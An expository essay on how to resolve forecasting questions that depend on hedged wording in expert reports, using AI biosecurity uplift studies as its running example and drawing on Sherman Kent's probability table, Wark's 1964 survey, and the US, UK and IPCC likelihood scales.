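# Resolving forecasting questions on hedged expert statements, with probability scales from intelligence and climate science

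## Forecasting questions that depend on what an expert report says

A forecasting question is about something nobody yet knows, usually a future event. People answer with probabilities, and once the answer is known, someone resolves the question and scores the forecasts. For example, Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, asked whether the US unemployment rate would stay above 5% through November 2021. The rate fell below 5% before then, so the question resolved No, and a forecast of 10% scored better than one of 90%.

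A forecasting question's resolution criteria are the written rules that decide its outcome, and its resolver is the person, panel or program that applies them. On Metaculus, the site's administrators resolve most questions, but for a few with unusually high potential impact, a "Resolution Council", a named individual or group, decides instead. Administrators resolve a yes-or-no question as Ambiguous when the facts remain unclear, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question's writer failed to provide for them. Forecasters receive no score in either case.

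Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract. It considers a question good if people reading the terms could agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome satisfies them. One reason is fairness, since a forecaster who read the terms carefully and reasonably should not lose points because the resolver read them differently. The more important reason for people who use the forecast is that ambiguous terms make it hard to interpret. Two forecasters can agree on every fact about AI and biology and still report 20% and 70% because only one of them counts a certain phrase as a yes, and the median of their answers then describes neither person's view of the world.

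### Why question writers turn to reports

A question about unemployment is easy to settle because a government office publishes the number, but no office publishes a number for how dangerous an AI system is. Question writers usually want to know about uplift, which is how much an AI system improves a person's ability to carry out a task, here an attack. Uplift is measured against what the same person could do without the system, typically with an internet connection and no AI.

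Even that definition is not fully settled. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists how leading organisations use the word "uplift". The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI safety institute applies it to bad actors carrying out harmful tasks in the real world. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses it for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks but gives no method for measuring it. OpenAI seldom uses the word, and has used it for the change in a model's performance from one version to the next, with no human in the comparison. A question that asks only whether somebody reports "uplift" leaves unclear which of these meanings counts.

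To observe uplift towards a biological weapon directly, researchers would have to give novices an AI system and watch them try to build the weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by an international group of experts for policymakers, explains that such a study might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention, and that its results could be dangerous to publish. Researchers therefore use harmless stand-ins, such as culturing low-risk bacteria. These studies are expensive, and most are small. A comparison table in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a laboratory study by Anthropic with 8 participants, a pilot trial with 10, and an OpenAI trial with 100. The OpenAI trial found at most mild uplift, which was not statistically significant.

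Larger studies have not settled the matter either. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In the same month, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) published *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a real laboratory on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 novices with language models finished the core sequence of tasks, as did five of the 76 with only the internet. The two results are compatible, since answering questions about a procedure and carrying it out are different skills. But they give an expert good reason to hedge, especially since the laboratory trial used models from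 mid-2025 and such studies go out of date as models improve.

Question writers who want an answer by a fixed date therefore cannot count on a decisive experiment. Instead, they usually name a body that weighs all this evidence, such as a developer, a government institute or an expert panel, and ask what it will write.

### Event questions and statement questions

An event question is about whether something happens in the world. For example, in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts and 22 top generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert's baseline estimate was 0.3%.

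A statement question is about whether a named source says something. One example is Metaculus' *When will Google first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which concerns a given level of CBRN uplift. Its forecasters are predicting a company's announcement, so the question would stay open if a system passed that level but Google didn't notice or didn't report it.

Metaculus draws much the same distinction in its rules, and concedes that question writers often leave it unclear which of the two they mean. A question about a candidate's electoral votes "according to the Electoral College" tracks an official act. A question about COVID-19 deaths "according to the CDC", the US public health agency, is about the deaths themselves, and the agency's figure is an acceptable approximation. If a source shuts down or becomes inadequate, administrators will by default look for a functional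 equivalent. That is sensible for a question about deaths, but using another source for a question about what one particular body will write would make it a different question, so the writer has to rule out substitution in the criteria.

The answer to a statement question does not always settle the matching event question. In 2020, Metaculus asked whether at least two public health agencies would claim before 2025 that China deliberately misreported COVID-19 infections. The question drew 206 forecasters and resolved No. That result is only weak evidence about whether China misreported infections, because agencies have diplomatic reasons for keeping quiet.

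A single document about an AI model can seem to answer both whether the model is dangerous and which safeguards its developer has applied. One example is the question *Will any LLM released by EOY 2025 be dangerously ASL-3* on Manifold, a site where users bet mostly in a play currency and whoever writes a question usually resolves it. ASL-3 is a level in Anthropic's safety policy, which the question quoted as covering systems that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse". In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. It said it had not determined whether the model had reached the threshold, only that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The question resolved Yes on 23 May. One trader had objected that the question was about what the model could do, and that Anthropic had announced only which safeguards it was applying. Someone replied that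 having to deploy the precautions is what makes a model ASL-3.

Both positions are reasonable answers to different questions. The answer to "Will Anthropic release a model under ASL-3 protections?" was plainly Yes, but on Anthropic's own account it was still open whether any released model substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. The author had promised to give large weight to Anthropic's statements but to follow his own judgement if he felt strongly enough, which allowed either reading.

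Some question writers deliberately combine expert statements with events in the world. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation*, which asks about people with a high-school education, resolves Yes if any one of five conditions holds by the end of 2029. One is that a listed body, such as the UK institute or the International AI Safety Report, "explicitly states" that AI has materially lowered the barriers for non-experts. Another is a documented attack or foiled attempt that AI materially enabled. A third is a new regulation that cites the risk as a justification. Accepting any of five conditions makes a Yes more likely but harder to interpret. Legislators can cite a risk that nobody has demonstrated, so the question could resolve Yes even if AI provided no uplift.

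A question purely about an event also has this problem if the only people who can observe the event are the ones writing the reports. Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* is about capability alone. A trader pointed out that a laboratory would probably announce nothing more definite than a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help, and asked how the author would treat that. The author replied that such wording would be too vague for a Yes, but that an announcement of rigorous experiments showing expert-level knowledge would probably be enough. After that, forecasters had to predict how a company would word its announcement as well as whether AI would have the capability.

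### A running example

The chapters that follow use one invented question. Body X is an expert institution that publishes regular assessments of AI, and the question reads:

"Will body X's next report state that AI systems give novices meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon?"

This is a statement question with a named source and a definite occasion, and at first sight it looks tidy. Now suppose that the report contains one of these four sentences about the current generation of AI systems:

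- "AI assistance is likely to provide novices with meaningful uplift."
- "AI assistance may provide novices with meaningful uplift."
- "We cannot rule out that AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift."
- "We found no evidence that AI assistance provides novices with meaningful uplift."

Most readers would resolve the question Yes on "is likely to provide". A pedant could reply that the body has called uplift likely and has not said that it exists, but few resolvers would side with him. "We found no evidence" gives a No, because the report does not contain the statement. (The matching event question stays open, since body X may have run no test that could have found uplift.)

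The phrases "may provide" and "cannot rule out" are hard to resolve. An honest reader could reasonably answer No for both, because the question requires a statement that AI systems give uplift, and saying that something is possible does not state that it is true. Intelligence agencies and climate scientists have published scales that attach numbers to words like "likely", but "may" implies no particular probability, so a sentence that relies on it does not amount to a finding.

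Another honest reader would answer Yes. Expert bodies rarely write flat assertions about weapons, and "may provide meaningful uplift" could be the strongest wording that body X ever uses. There is also a case for counting "cannot rule out", because developers act on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models after failing to rule out that the models could help novices develop weapons. If the question writer wanted to know when experts would start to treat the danger as a real possibility, a "cannot rule out" statement would mark that point.

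The question's wording doesn't settle which of these readers is right. Both read it carefully, and they would discover their disagreement only when the report came out.

### What a hedge can qualify

Part of the difficulty is that a hedge, a word a writer uses to avoid a flat assertion, can apply to the probability of the event, the quality of the evidence or the size of the effect. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues reports something about each. A statistical model that pooled all five laboratory tasks gave an 85.5% probability that language models raise a novice's success rate at all on a typical task of this kind. The model estimated a 1.42-fold rise, with a 95% credible interval (the range to which the model assigns 95% probability) from 0.74, a fall of about a quarter, to 2.62. The evidence was limited. Only nine people in the whole trial finished the core sequence, and the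 researchers turned to the pooled analysis after the fact because the planned tests had so little statistical power.

Someone summarising the same trial data could fairly write that AI assistance probably helps novices in the laboratory, that it helps them modestly, or that limited evidence suggests it helps them. A resolver of the running example might accept "probably helps" as a Yes, reject "modestly" because modest is less than meaningful, and hesitate over "limited evidence suggests".

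The probability of uplift also depends on how large an effect counts. The 85.5% is the chance of any benefit, however slight. A log-normal curve fitted to the published interval gives about a 40% chance that success rates rise by half or more, and about a 13% chance that they double. Two bodies could therefore agree about the trial, yet one could call meaningful uplift likely because it takes "meaningful" to mean any real improvement, while the other could call it unlikely because it takes the word to mean a doubling.

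Question writers have tried to define the size in words, with mixed success. Manifold's *[Carlini questions] AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* depends on whether a model can "meaningfully improve" what non-experts can do. The author adds that acting like a somewhat better search engine is not enough and that the model must make people "significantly better", but "significantly" is also vague. Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* to pandemic agents resolves Yes if a new report finds "far easier access" for people with language models, and No if it finds little change from two inconclusive 2024 studies. A modest benefit falls between the two. For ambiguous cases, the author named two outside people to consult and said the majority view would prevail.

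*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that uplift studies should describe how AI changes what people do, and should not test whether uplift occurred "as a single binary inference", because regulators do not currently face a go/no-go decision that needs one. This is a fair point about research design, but it is of little help to a forecaster, whose question must still be resolved. It also suggests that these reports will keep giving descriptions when a resolver needs a yes-or-no answer.

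Reports often describe the quality of the evidence in a separate clause. In its First Key Update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says that AI systems "could soon assist" users in developing biological weapons, though the evidence "remains limited and contested". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a stronger claim about how much AI helps. It says that studies and benchmarks suggest AI provides substantially more help than the internet alone, but that larger studies are needed to confirm this. That wording at least lets readers see which doubt applies to which part of the claim.

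A bare "may" gives no such help. Body X could write "may provide meaningful uplift" because it is fairly sure of some effect but doubts that it is large, because a single weak study points to a large effect, or because it thinks any effect is improbable but too serious to leave out. The resolver cannot tell from the sentence which of these reasons applies.

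## Sherman Kent's odds table and his rule for "possible"

American intelligence officers had the same difficulty in 1951 with the phrase "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, drew up a table in response that matched a few words to odds. He also made a rule that "possible" and its synonyms should carry no odds. The rule matters more than the table for anyone resolving a question on "may provide meaningful uplift", because "may" is one of the words the rule covers.

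Kent was a historian who left Yale for wartime intelligence work. According to *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates* (1994), a CIA-published collection of his essays, he joined the agency in late 1950 as deputy head of its new Office of National Estimates and ran the office from 1952 to 1967. The office produced National Intelligence Estimates (NIEs), papers that gave the US government the combined judgment of its intelligence agencies. Much of their content concerned things nobody in Washington could know for certain, such as what Soviet leaders intended.

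### The Yugoslav estimate

NIE 29-51, issued on 20 March 1951, was an estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. Tito, its communist leader, had broken with Moscow, and the Soviet satellite states on his borders were building up their armies. *Yugoslavia*, a CIA briefing paper written soon afterwards, quotes the estimate's main conclusion, in which a single sentence calls it "impossible to determine" which course the Kremlin was likely to adopt and adds that an attack in 1951 "should be considered a serious possibility".

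The drafters had changed this wording several times without attaching odds to it. The 13 February draft of the CIA's *NIE-29* (1951) said that the possibility of an attack "cannot be overlooked", but that recent signs neither proved nor disproved an intention to launch one. A week later the CIA drafters had changed the wording to "a serious possibility", and on 2 March a CIA revision proposed "a real possibility". The final text went back to "serious". In May, the agencies' *Review of the Conclusions of NIE-29* (CIA, 1951) repeated the phrase and said that recent developments gave it "added emphasis". A reader could guess from this that the agencies were now more worried, but could not tell how likely they thought an attack was, before or after.

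In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalls that a few days after the March estimate appeared, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds "serious possibility" stood for. Kent said he personally put them at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The chairman was surprised, because he and his staff had understood the phrase to mean something much less likely. Kent then asked his colleagues on the Board of National Estimates, who had worked on the text and had all agreed to the wording. Their lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and their highest 80 to 20.

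The disagreement inside the board disturbed Kent more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate in about five months, and he wondered whether the board had been agreeing on wording all that time without agreeing on what it meant. The episode shows that a question writer can't rely on the resolver asking a report's authors what they meant, since this board's members would have given conflicting answers about whether they considered an attack likely.

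### The table

Kent worked out his remedy with Max Foster, a lawyer on the board. They first listed 11 words and phrases that seemed to express different degrees of probability and tried to give each one a number. They soon saw that the evidence behind an estimate was too inexact to justify such fine distinctions, and that even when a writer had precise odds in mind, the reader would not learn them from the word. So they started again from the numbers and settled on five levels between impossibility (0%) and certainty (100%). Kent gave each level a central value and a margin. The central value plus or minus the margin gives the band, the range of probabilities that the term covers.

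| Term | Central value | Give or take about | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points | 2–12% |

The bands do not cover the whole scale. The gap between 60% and 63% hardly matters, since Kent wrote "about" before each margin. The gap between 12% and 20% is harder to explain as rounding, and it leaves an analyst who thinks an event has a 15% chance with no term for it. The table also has no term for chances above zero but below 2%, such as the 0.3% annual risk that the median biosecurity expert gave for a human-caused epidemic.

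The table is also asymmetric. Kent put "probable" at 75% but "probably not" at 30%, rather than 25%. In his note to readers of estimates, though, he explained that "unlikely", which he lists as a synonym of "probably not", means odds of about three to one against. His example was a forecast that Fidel Castro was unlikely to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, which a reader should take as a 25% chance that he would. Both figures lie inside the 20–40% band, so the mismatch probably mattered to few people in 1964, but a resolver who has to convert "unlikely" into a single number can find support in Kent's essay for either 25% or 30%.

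Kent's colleagues did not always use his numbers. Smith (1969), in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates*, restated Kent's advice for fellow intelligence officers, but in a worked example took "probably" to mean about a 60% chance. That is below Kent's band for "probable" and at the top of his band for "chances about even".

The table never became official. Some people pasted it on their office walls, and a few wanted to print it inside the back cover of every estimate, but others ignored it or laughed, and Foster soon left. Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, so the words in his table never became calibrated terms, meaning probability words for which the issuing body has published a numerical range. (US intelligence adopted official ranges much later.) Meanwhile, the list of accepted synonyms kept growing. "Likely", "we believe" and "we estimate" came to mean "probable",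 and "we doubt" came to mean "probably not". Kent recalled that "we believe" came in through the CIA's director, General Walter Bedell Smith, because a drafter was in no position to tell him that his handwritten revision broke the rules.

That last problem still occurs. A technical team may choose its words by a scale, and a senior editor who has never looked at the scale may change them the day before publication.

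### "Possible" carries no odds

Kent thought the board had made a more basic mistake than choosing a vague phrase. It had not separated the things it could estimate odds for from the things it could not. He illustrated the difference with a briefing officer who describes a newly photographed airfield. The officer can state as fact that the airfield exists, because the camera recorded it. He can say it is "almost certainly" military, because the only aircraft on it are military. It is harder to say whether the other country will lengthen the runway, because its government may not have decided yet. The officer may feel bold enough to say "probably". If not, he can say it is "possible", which tells his listeners that the extension is neither certain nor impossible.

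Kent wanted writers to use "possible" only when something is important but the evidence does not support any odds. They should then call it possible without adding odds. He treated "conceivable", "could", "may", "might" and "perhaps" as synonyms. A writer who uses one of these words is stating a bare possibility, with no odds attached.

Kent therefore set what he called the first cardinal rule, that nobody should modify "possible" or any of its stand-ins. The rule forbids "serious possibility", "distinct possibility", "barely possible", "may well" and "just could". A modifier makes the word seem to express a degree of probability, but neither the writer nor the reader can tell which degree.

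Kent's racetrack example shows how little "possible" means without a modifier. Ten horses are in the starting gate, and it is possible that any of them will win, including the favourite and one with three legs. The word can therefore describe a 1% chance or a 90% chance, and it doesn't help a reader decide which horse to back.

Kent still considered "possible" useful, because readers who see that the agencies bothered to mention a possibility may start planning for it. This works only if writers use the word sparingly, since readers learn to skip possibilities when a report is full of trivial ones. Smith similarly held that "possible" or "may be" expressed no judgment of probability, but that the decision to mention something at all was a judgment that it was worth bearing in mind.

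Smith also asked how to score such a statement afterwards, which is close to a resolver's problem. If an estimate called an event possible and the event occurred, he would mark the estimate correct, but he doubted whether its authors deserved any credit, because so many things are possible. One can add that if the event had not occurred, the estimate would not have been wrong either.

Under Kent's rule, the running example, "AI assistance may provide novices with meaningful uplift", means that body X has not ruled out uplift and thinks it important enough to mention. A resolver cannot infer from it whether the probability of uplift is above or below 50%. This reading depends on body X using "may" as Kent did, and he acknowledged that many people don't. In ordinary speech "possible" often means a fairly low probability, under 40%, 30% or 20%, as in the descending series "certain, probable,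 possible". American photo-interpreters, who identified buildings and equipment in aerial photographs, called a function "possible" when the evidence made it more likely than the alternatives they had considered. Kent reckoned that their "possible" matched his "probable". If the body has not published its own definition, a resolver cannot assume that it uses Kent's.

Kent noted in a footnote that "could" can describe a capability as well as serve as a synonym for "possible". His example said that the Soviets could develop a certain radar, though there was no evidence that they were doing so. Here "could" means that they have the means to do it, and an analyst might be quite sure of that. The February drafts of the Yugoslav estimate show how easily a writer can move from describing capability to suggesting likelihood. The draft of 13 February treated the satellites' ability to attack and their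 intention to attack as separate matters. The revision of 20 February went from their capability for a successful attack to the "serious possibility" of one in a single sentence. Likewise, "AI systems could help novices" might describe what a system did in a test, or it might mean only that such help cannot be ruled out. A resolver might accept the first meaning as a finding and reject the second.

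### Stacked hedges and the important 30% chance

Estimates often contained two hedges in a row, as in "we believe it likely that". On Kent's list, both "we believe" and "likely" mean about 75%. If both count, the probability is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, which lowers the odds from three to one to about 1.3 to one. Kent thought this ridiculous. In his experience, writers added "we believe" out of modesty, because "it is likely" alone sounded too sure, and they almost never meant to lower the odds. He would have ruled that "likely" sets the odds and that the introductory verb does not change them.

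The multiplication is doubtful because it assumes that the event cannot happen if the belief is mistaken. If the event instead has some chance *p* in those cases, the total is 0.56 + 0.25*p*, which can lie anywhere from 56% to 81%, so the two hedges do not determine a single number. Kent's ruling is simpler and probably closer to what writers mean. For doubled possibilities, such as "it might be possible for", he recommended writing just "it is possible".

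Kent had no neat answer to a problem he called vexing. If analysts believe there is a 30% chance of something very serious, under his table they should write "unlikely" or "probably not". Those words would be accurate, but they would reassure most readers, even though a 30% chance of a disaster is a reason to act. Kent said only that there were many ways around this and that they took a few more words. The obvious one is to give the number, as he did in the note about Castro and the U-2.

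The best-known failure of his own office partly reflects this problem. In September 1962, a month before American officials learned of Soviet missiles in Cuba, an estimate gave readers the impression that the Soviets would not put them there. Smith pointed out that the paper never said "probably not" and that its tone created this impression. He thought the authors had wanted to say that such a move was unlikely, but so grave that the government should prepare for it anyway. He supposed that people would still have marked the estimate as wrong if it had said this.

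An assessment of AI and biological weapons could easily contain the same kind of judgment. A question that resolves Yes only on "likely" or stronger would resolve No for both a 30% and a 3% chance of meaningful uplift, although a government would want to treat the two very differently.

### The objection of the "poets"

Some of Kent's colleagues opposed the whole project. He called them "poets" and people like himself "mathematicians", and admitted he meant "poets" a little unkindly. By his account, they believed that a writer can convey only a general sense of uncertain human affairs. One of them accused him of using artificial definitions to give language a bogus precision, and wanted to keep using "just possible", "may well" and "doubtless" as people do in conversation.

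Kent answered with a sentence in which the Soviet leader Khrushchev "may well" have had something in the back of his mind. The word "well" hints at higher odds. The author could not have defended "probably" on the evidence, so he implied it, and Kent called this fudging. The poets usually replied by inviting him to write something without fudging.

On "may well" Kent has the better case, because the hint is either worth defending or worth leaving out.

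Kent himself gives the poets' best argument, which is that many readers are poets too and will read loosely however carefully the writer has chosen his words. He accepted this as true and said he deplored it. The argument is weaker for a forecasting question, because the resolution criteria can specify which table the resolver and the forecasters should use. But that helps only if the report's authors used the same table.

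### David Wark's survey

Kent's essay appeared in the same issue of the CIA's journal as a survey of how intelligence officers and their readers understood such words. For *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, Wark collected answers from 240 intelligence analysts and from 63 policy officers in the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. The analysts' questionnaire listed 41 expressions without context. For each, respondents could mark a multiple of 10 from 0 to 100 as the chances out of 100, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number fit. Wark counted an expression as having a consensus if at least 70% of respondents came within 10 points of the most frequent answer.

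Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed. The table shows some of them alongside the words that Kent wanted to keep free of odds.

| Expression | Analysts' most frequent answer | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers' most frequent answer | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 99% | 90 | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 90% | 70 | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 80% | 20 | 79% |
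| May | 50 | 73% | not asked | not asked |
| Might | 50 | 66% | 50 | 59% |
| Could | 50 | 60% | 50 | 56% |
| Possibly | 50 | 53% | 50 | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 (two peaks) | 49% | 70 | 55% |

Nine in ten analysts roughly agreed on what "probably" meant, but fewer than half roughly agreed on "serious possibility". Most answers for "serious possibility" ranged from 25 to 95 percent, about as wide a range as Kent's board had given thirteen years earlier.

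"May" narrowly passed the test, and Wark's closing list of agreed definitions gives it a range of 40 to 60 percent. A resolver who took that list at face value would read "may provide meaningful uplift" as meaning that uplift is about as likely as not.

This reading is unsafe because of how Wark recorded the answers. When someone marked several adjacent figures, he entered only their mean. He noted that Kent's range for "possible", 10 to 90, would have been recorded as 50. An entry of 50 could therefore come from an analyst who thought "may" means even odds or from one who thought it means almost anything, and the consensus test could not distinguish the two. If 33 analysts in a hundred had marked 50 and another 40 had marked everything from 10 to 90, Wark would have recorded 73% agreement. Ranges of 10 to 70 and 30 to 90 would also have counted as agreement, since their means are 40 and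 60.

Wark does not report how many people marked ranges. The form offered only multiples of ten, yet the analysts' most frequent answer for "probably" was 75, most likely because many of them marked both 70 and 80. None of the 41 expressions was "an even chance", so we cannot check how people would have answered for a phrase that means 50%. Nearly half of the analysts' answers for "possibly" fell outside 40 to 60, which also fits poorly with even odds. Some respondents may well have meant 50%, but the survey gives no good reason to assign "may" or "possibly" a band around 50%.

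Other results support Kent's view that "we believe" leaves the odds unchanged. The most frequent answer for a sentence beginning "we believe the chances are good that" was 70, the same as for "good chance" on its own. Analysts' most frequent answer for a sentence with "may well" was also 70, well above the 50 for "may", but only 43% of them answered within 10 points of it. This supports both the poets' view that "well" conveys higher odds and Kent's view that readers cannot tell how much higher, though the evidence is weak because the sentence contained other hedges. The most frequent answer for both "unlikely" and "probably not" was 20, below the 30% in Kent's table, so he was right to worry about underselling an important 30% chance.

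Wark ran the survey informally and acknowledged that supervisors' attitudes or discussion within offices could have biased it. He also suspected that people who disliked numerical definitions had not replied. Only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every probability expression.

Respondents were less willing to put numbers on words for size. Asked about a "significant" portion of something, 34% said that no range was suitable, and the most common choice among the rest was 20–50%. For "considerable", 47% said that no range was suitable. Body X could therefore follow Kent's table exactly, write that meaningful uplift is "probable", and still leave readers guessing how much uplift it meant.

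## The likelihood and confidence scales of US intelligence, UK intelligence and the IPCC

Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary, but US intelligence, UK intelligence and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, have since published official ones. Each has a likelihood scale, which matches words such as "likely" to ranges of probability, and a separate confidence scale, which rates the evidence behind a judgment. The likelihood scales share many words but give them different ranges. An event with a 60% chance is "likely" on the US and UK scales but "about as likely as not" on the IPCC scale. A question that resolves Yes if a report calls an event "likely" can therefore resolve differently depending on which scale the report uses.

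### How US intelligence adopted a scale

In the early 1970s, senior American officials complained that intelligence papers hid how uncertain their conclusions were. This criticism, above all from Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth, led the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) to try using percentages, according to *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014). The title comes from General Samuel Wilson, who took over the agency during the trial and thought his analysts could give percentages if weather forecasters could. DIA was already more willing to use numbers than most intelligence agencies, and had printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates.

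From January 1976, DIA analysts marked their judgments in selected papers with a percentage for the probability that the judgment was right and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. At the end of the trial, DIA asked 750 readers of one series of papers whether these marks were useful, and 128 replied. Most of them favoured the percentages, but the letters drew little enthusiasm. That July, DIA extended the percentages to all major judgments in the series and dropped the letters. Since only about one reader in six replied, the respondents may mostly have been people who already liked numbers.

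The percentages lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years longer. Marchio found no definitive explanation for why they ended, but he thinks an important reason was that their supporters left, Ellsworth in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. Other readers had never cared much about them. In a 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and readers of intelligence, nobody mentioned the numerical experiments as an example to follow. Some of the analysts who took part also worried that a percentage would make a hunch look more exact than it was.

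For decades afterwards, some papers defined their own scales. A 1983 estimate of the Soviet space programme, for example, used five steps from "very low" (less than 10%) to "very high" (more than 90%). Pressure for a common standard grew after the agencies' mistaken 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. In 2004 Congress ordered checks on whether intelligence papers expressed uncertainty properly, and soon afterwards the council responsible for National Intelligence Estimates began adding a box to them that explained its terms.

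The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, introduced the numerical ranges in January 2015 in *Analytic Standards* (2015), better known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). By May 2025, ODNI had made two technical amendments to the directive without changing the scale. They concerned annual training and the official who hears complaints about bias in analysis.

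### The three scales

British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, which belongs to the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA). The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the yardstick's official ranges. The IPCC's *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) lists seven main terms and three extra ones that authors may use when appropriate. The table puts rough counterparts in the same row.

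| ICD 203 (US) | Probability Yardstick (UK) | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| – | – | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |
| Almost no chance, or remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Extremely unlikely (extra term): 0–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Unlikely, or improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
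| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to below 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
| – | – | More likely than not (extra term): above 50% to 100% |
| Likely, or probable: 55–80% | Likely, or probable: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Very likely, or highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to below 100% | Extremely likely (extra term): 95–100% |
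| – | – | Virtually certain: 99–100% |

ICD 203 offers two sets of terms for the same seven probability bands. It strongly encourages analysts to use only one set in a paper, and those who mix them must include a note that corresponding terms mean the same probability. A resolver can therefore treat "probable" in an American paper as the same as "likely". The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for risks below 1%.

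The British bands have gaps, so an estimate of 22% falls between "highly unlikely" and "unlikely". The gaps matter little if analysts estimate in steps of five percentage points, because every multiple of five from 5% to 95% except 50% has a term. An analyst who thinks the odds are exactly even must choose a term for higher or lower odds, or use words outside the yardstick. PHIA's analytical standards allow other wording as long as analysts explain what it means.

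In a British intelligence report, "realistic possibility" means a chance a little below even. The phrase resembles those Kent wanted to ban, which add a modifier to "possible", but it is a calibrated term because the British have published a range for it. In a company's safety report, where nobody has defined it, the same phrase could mean almost any probability.

The UK government prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgments do not rest on quantitative data, and a reader might take "55%" as more precise than it is. Mastrandrea and colleagues, writing for the IPCC, prefer a numerical range or a full probability distribution to any of the terms in the table when the evidence allows. The British argument is somewhat persuasive for judgments about foreign leaders' intentions, but figures still matter to a resolver because a question can use a reported number directly, but can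 be no more precise than the band if the report gives only a word.

The yardstick appears in public documents as well as secret ones. Defence Intelligence, part of the UK's Ministry of Defence, uses it in updates on the war in Ukraine, and a British assessment of AI and cyber attacks also uses it.

The IPCC's 2010 guidance note, which kept the likelihood scale from the fourth assessment, appears to be still in use for the seventh, now under way. *Background material* (2026), an IPCC briefing for workshops held that February, cites the note when explaining how authors qualify their findings, although the IPCC neither reviewed nor endorsed the briefing. The IPCC (2026) then invited experts to review the first draft of the new volume on physical science between 10 August and 2 October. The note has long been criticised. Janzwood, in *Confident, likely, or both?*, examines three IPCC special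 reports and observes that the distinctions between the note's scales remain unclear. Miersch and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, propose an updated version for evidence about climate policies.

### Bands that divide the line and bands that nest

ICD 203 divides probabilities from 1% to 99% into adjacent bands that overlap only at their boundary values. An American analyst who calls an event "likely" puts its chance between 55% and 80%, and so not at 90%.

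The IPCC's ranges are nested. "Likely" means a probability of 66% to 100% and "very likely" means 90% to 100%, so any event that is very likely is also likely. Similarly, anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

Three probabilities show what this does to the wording.

| Probability | ICD 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC, narrowest term | Another IPCC term that also applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
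| 60% | Likely | Likely | About as likely as not | More likely than not |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely | More likely than not |

The three scales use similar terms for a 10% chance, although 10% is at the edge of the IPCC's band, and Mastrandrea and colleagues say the edges can be "fuzzy". A 60% chance counts as "likely" on some of the scales but not all. For an 85% chance, the IPCC's term sounds weaker than the other two.

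Suppose the experts at body X put the chance that AI systems give novices meaningful uplift towards a biological weapon at 60%. They will write "likely" if they follow ICD 203, but probably "about as likely as not" if they follow the IPCC. A question that requires "likely" or stronger would resolve Yes in the first case and No in the second. Forecasters therefore need to know which scale the experts use, even if they already know the experts' estimate.

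The three scales' ranges for "likely" overlap only between 66% and 75%, and their ranges for "unlikely" only between 25% and 33%. Outside those overlaps, the scales can differ widely. A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale, a "realistic possibility" on the British one and "about as likely as not" on the IPCC's. A 2% chance is "unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the American scale uses "unlikely" only for chances of 20% or more.

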